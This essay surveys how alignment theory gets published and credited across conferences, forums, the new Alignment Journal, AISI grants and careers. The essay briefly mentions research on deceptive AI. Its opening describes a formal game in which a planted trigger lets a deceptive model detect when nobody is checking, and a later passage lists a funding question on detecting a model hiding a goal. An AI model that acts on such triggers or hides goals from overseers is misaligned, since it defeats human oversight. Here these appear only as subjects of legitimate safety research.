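A theorist can get academic credit for this kind of work by turning a story about how an AI could fail into a formal game, as the ITCS paper does. Its planted trigger is a simple version of whatever might let a deceptive model detect that nobody is checking. Giving the attacker and the defender exact rules made it possible to prove theorems that referees could verify.

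### Estimates

A physics-style estimate is usually published as a paper with a derivation and measurements. This combination is familiar at machine learning conferences. In 2025, AISTATS published a paper by Murfet's group that defined a local version of the learning coefficient λ and tested a way to estimate it.

In the same year, ICLR accepted a paper by two ARC researchers, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, on estimating how often a language model produces a very rare output. One family of methods samples inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects the estimate for that bias. The other extrapolates from the model's internal activity, which is closer to what ARC hopes to do. Both beat ordinary sampling, and the referees accepted the paper even though the second family did worse than the first.

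These examples show that such papers can be accepted, but not how many similar ones referees turn down. There seem to be no published acceptance rates for them. The Alignment Journal began inviting papers in 2026. In *An alignment journal features and policies*, its founders argue that machine learning conferences serve alignment badly because they overvalue short-term capabilities, undervalue long-term understanding, and have rushed, poorly motivated reviewers. The founders are making the case for their own venue, so we should discount this somewhat. The theorists may also be partly at fault. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Rohin Shah argued that many theoretical proposals remain disconnected and discussed how to make them more useful to people who run experiments.

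The 2025 meeting of ILIAD, a conference series on the mathematics of alignment, published some reviewers' comments, which show what sympathetic reviewers ask for. One paper models a predictor with limited capacity, which it can use for separate circuits for individual tasks or for circuits that take more capacity but help with every task. The approximate solution predicts that general abilities appear abruptly once capacity passes a threshold, and the computed solutions were close to the approximation. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, made criticisms that a physicist would probably also have made. He noted that the paper doesn't explain why so many general circuits appear at once and that it is unclear which parameter values are reasonable, and he found it heavy on algebra relative to intuition.

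The larger conferences seem to be making room for alignment. The proceedings of AAAI (2026), a general AI conference, include a special track on the subject.

### Clearer concepts

Deconfusion has no standard unit of output and may take the form of a definition, a statement of an open problem, or an essay. Most of it appears on the Alignment Forum and the connected site LessWrong, where readers comment and vote. LessWrong also reviews older posts each year and features the fifty or so that have held up best. The people who built the Alignment Forum said they might have founded a journal or a conference two decades earlier, but they now expected a website to provide faster and more comprehensive review.

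Readers sometimes check a posted result faster than most journals could. Kosoy once posted a conjecture about how far an agent's best behaviour determines its utility function. A reader asked whether one could change the function slightly in a situation the agent never reaches, and she agreed that the conjecture was false as stated. The same reader later offered a counterexample to another of her claims, and she found a mistake in the counterexample.

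But the Alignment Journal's founders say that only the most popular posts get deep expert review, and that academic institutions don't reward experts for providing it. Votes show what readers of the site liked, but a hiring committee has no way to interpret them.

Distrust between the two communities makes this worse. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, report that some academics consider alignment work sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, while some alignment researchers consider academic work slow, timid and obsessed with credentials. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel see substantial truth in many of these criticisms.

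Soares objected in 2018 that academic publishing in AI had no venue where researchers could announce that they had become a little less confused about something. He thought it was hard to convince people of the value of such results because they usually sound obvious once stated. He apologised that his own papers for academic audiences had poorly explained what he had been confused about.

In the same update, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless somebody made a decision to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. It gave several reasons:

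- Its researchers were in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time from having new ones.
- A better understanding of how to aim an AI might also help people build more powerful AI. Some ideas carry little risk of this. Interval arithmetic, for example, keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't make a computer faster. Other ideas are more like probability theory, which helped people invent machine learning. MIRI thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind an idea would turn out to be.
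- Researchers had been holding back from ideas that might be dangerous to publish. They reported that they could think more freely in closed rooms where everyone had agreed not to share what they said.

Soares mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of MIRI's problem about agents that build successors. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", because he wasn't putting much time into writing papers.

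MIRI expected this policy to cause substantial problems by making it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism from outside, and show donors that its work was worth funding. It didn't mention the effect on its employees' careers, but someone who spends three years on private research has almost nothing to show the next employer. This would matter less to senior staff who planned to stay than to a recent graduate.

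Conceptual work can still earn academic credit when an established discipline already publishes work of that kind. Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein published a paper on decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. At the 2025 ILIAD conference, Abram Demski presented conditions under which a decision problem is "fair", meaning that it penalises an agent only for its decisions. He then proved when an agent following one particular theory would have no reason to rewrite itself. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that mathematicians might find the proofs anticlimactic, because the contribution was "conceptual clarification through formalization rather than surprising theorems".

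### The four standards compared

The last column of this table is a judgement, because nobody seems to have measured what each kind of work does for an applicant.

| Standard | Unit of output | Where it appears | Who judges it | Value for an academic post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A theorem with its proof | COLT, ITCS, NeurIPS, logic conferences | Specialist referees | High, especially in computer science |
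| Worst-case argument | A proposed method, or a story that breaks one | ARC's website, the Alignment Forum | Anyone who tries to break it, or the judges of a contest | Low, unless someone turns it into a theorem |
| Physics-style estimate | A derivation with measurements | ICLR, AISTATS and similar conferences | Machine learning referees | High in machine learning, less certain in mathematics |
| Deconfusion | A definition, problem statement or essay | Forums, ILIAD, occasionally a philosophy journal | Readers who vote and comment, sometimes referees | Low, except where philosophers recognise the topic |

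### A funder with a list of questions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s Alignment Project may change some of these entries, because universities value researchers who bring in grants. According to AISI, the grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Grant holders can also receive computing power and regular advice from an alignment researcher. Other countries have joined in, including Canada, where four projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

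The project welcomes theorems. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, is one of its expert advisers. AISI quotes her as saying that provable guarantees are the right approach when a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure, as it would if a capable AI were searching for ways around it.

UK AISI's learning-theory call asks for several kinds of result. Some of its questions need a theorem:

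- Could an agent favour simple hypotheses, as AIXI does, and still find the best plan and calculate its regret in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the length of the hypothesis? AISI wants guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware developers use.
- If developers keep training a finished model, how quickly can it forget its safety constraints? AISI would like a proved upper limit.
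- Can an AI decline questions it might answer unsafely, while its overseer still learns as much as possible and the total cost to people stays bounded?

Other problems need an estimate. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule, and the call is for a few quantities that would describe training in the same way. A good theory would predict whether a training run recovers after someone corrupts its data.

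In a debate where each side can check whether the other is following a set of rules, adding consistent rules might eliminate false arguments faster than true ones. One question in the call requires researchers to state this hypothesis formally and then test it.

A good answer to most of these questions would also make a normal COLT or ICLR paper, so a grant holder is less likely to face the choice MIRI's staff described between useful and publishable work. A few questions are less straightforward. The call includes finding a measurable sign that a model is hiding a goal, for example, and researchers would first have to define what it means for a model to have a goal.

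### ILIAD and a new journal

The first ILIAD conference, in 2024, had about 120 participants and produced nine workshop papers. The proceedings took more than eight months to appear, which Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel called "silly". They admitted assigning reviewers at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise. For the 2025 meeting, the organisers offered reviewers up to $500 a paper, including $100 for a summary telling readers the paper's strengths and weaknesses. *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* invited more than 100 people to a third meeting in August 2026, where participants would propose and run the sessions.

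A workshop paper brings less credit than a journal article, and the organisers have since founded the Alignment Journal. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) said they wanted participation to be "credibly status-accruing". In September the editors were inviting selected papers, and they planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

*The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* describes what the editors will accept. A paper's main claim has to remain significant if you delete any particular model, dataset or benchmark from it. Theorems, protocols with an analysed guarantee, and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong" all qualify. The editors also want counterexamples to claimed guarantees, and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. Someone could therefore get academic credit for breaking a proposal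 in Christiano's style, or for showing, as MIRI did with the off switch, why the obvious definitions don't work. A paper doesn't have to be strictly new if it brings existing ideas together with real insight.

The editors will reject some other work without review, including reports of findings from inside a model, unless the author makes a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They will also reject research agendas without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Alignment theorists have often presented their ideas as research agendas.

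It is still unclear how much philosophy the journal will publish. When a reader asked about speculative work, an editor answered that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning". The editor also said there would be no point in founding a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and invited people to compile a list of good examples. Deconfusion work will probably be accepted most easily when it includes some mathematics, as Demski's did.

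The journal plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer of a 20-page paper would earn $600 for an ordinary review delivered within three weeks, or $1,500 for an excellent review delivered within two weeks if they also wrote the public summary. Paying reviewers might lead them to read proofs more carefully, but some of the best-qualified people, such as AISI researchers, generally can't accept the money.

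The rule on expanded conference papers seems unhelpful. An author can submit an expanded version, but the editors say that adding the proofs the conference version left out isn't enough. Those proofs may be the part that most needs checking, as with "Logical Induction". The editors leave the final decision to each paper's reviewers.

The journal also requires every paper to be on a public preprint server. In October 2026, the usual one, arXiv, began limiting each author to two new submissions a month. This will hardly affect a mathematician who writes three papers a year, but it could hold back someone who works alone and uses AI to prove many small theorems, giving them a reason to combine their results into fewer, longer papers. The limit restricts a larger group less, since its members can take turns submitting. It doesn't apply to forums or to ECCC, a complexity theory server that the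 journal also accepts.

### What we know about careers

Nobody appears to have tracked the careers of people who publish alignment theory. We don't know how many apply for academic posts, how many get one, or whether forum posts and contest prizes help or hurt their chances. The Alignment Journal's founders say that workshops don't provide the formal publications people need to advance. That is plausible, but they offer no figures.

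Jobs outside universities are more visible. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, where Murfet leads research, joined to form Sequent. Iliad, which organises the conferences, also runs an intensive course, and Gietelink Oldenziel announced three more cohorts of its fellowship for 2026. These routes may suit a mathematician who doesn't need a permanent post, but they depend on a few funders. Even an established programme can fail to raise money, as CORAL did when it applied for funding for a third researcher.

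The journal's editors and advisers provide a few anecdotal examples. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 for work in arithmetic geometry, is a professor at Toronto and also works on AI safety at OpenAI. Murfet contributed to algebraic geometry before he turned to alignment, and he gave up a lectureship at Melbourne that was equivalent to a tenured post in the United States. Christiano and Kosoy lead research at organisations outside universities.

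These people are a poor guide for a beginner, because the journal chose them for their prominence. Tsimerman won his medal for mathematics unrelated to alignment, so his case shows only that an established mathematician can move into the field. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a more encouraging example, because he is an associate professor at MIT and much of his research consists of formal models of alignment problems, including a game about whether a machine will let a person switch it off.
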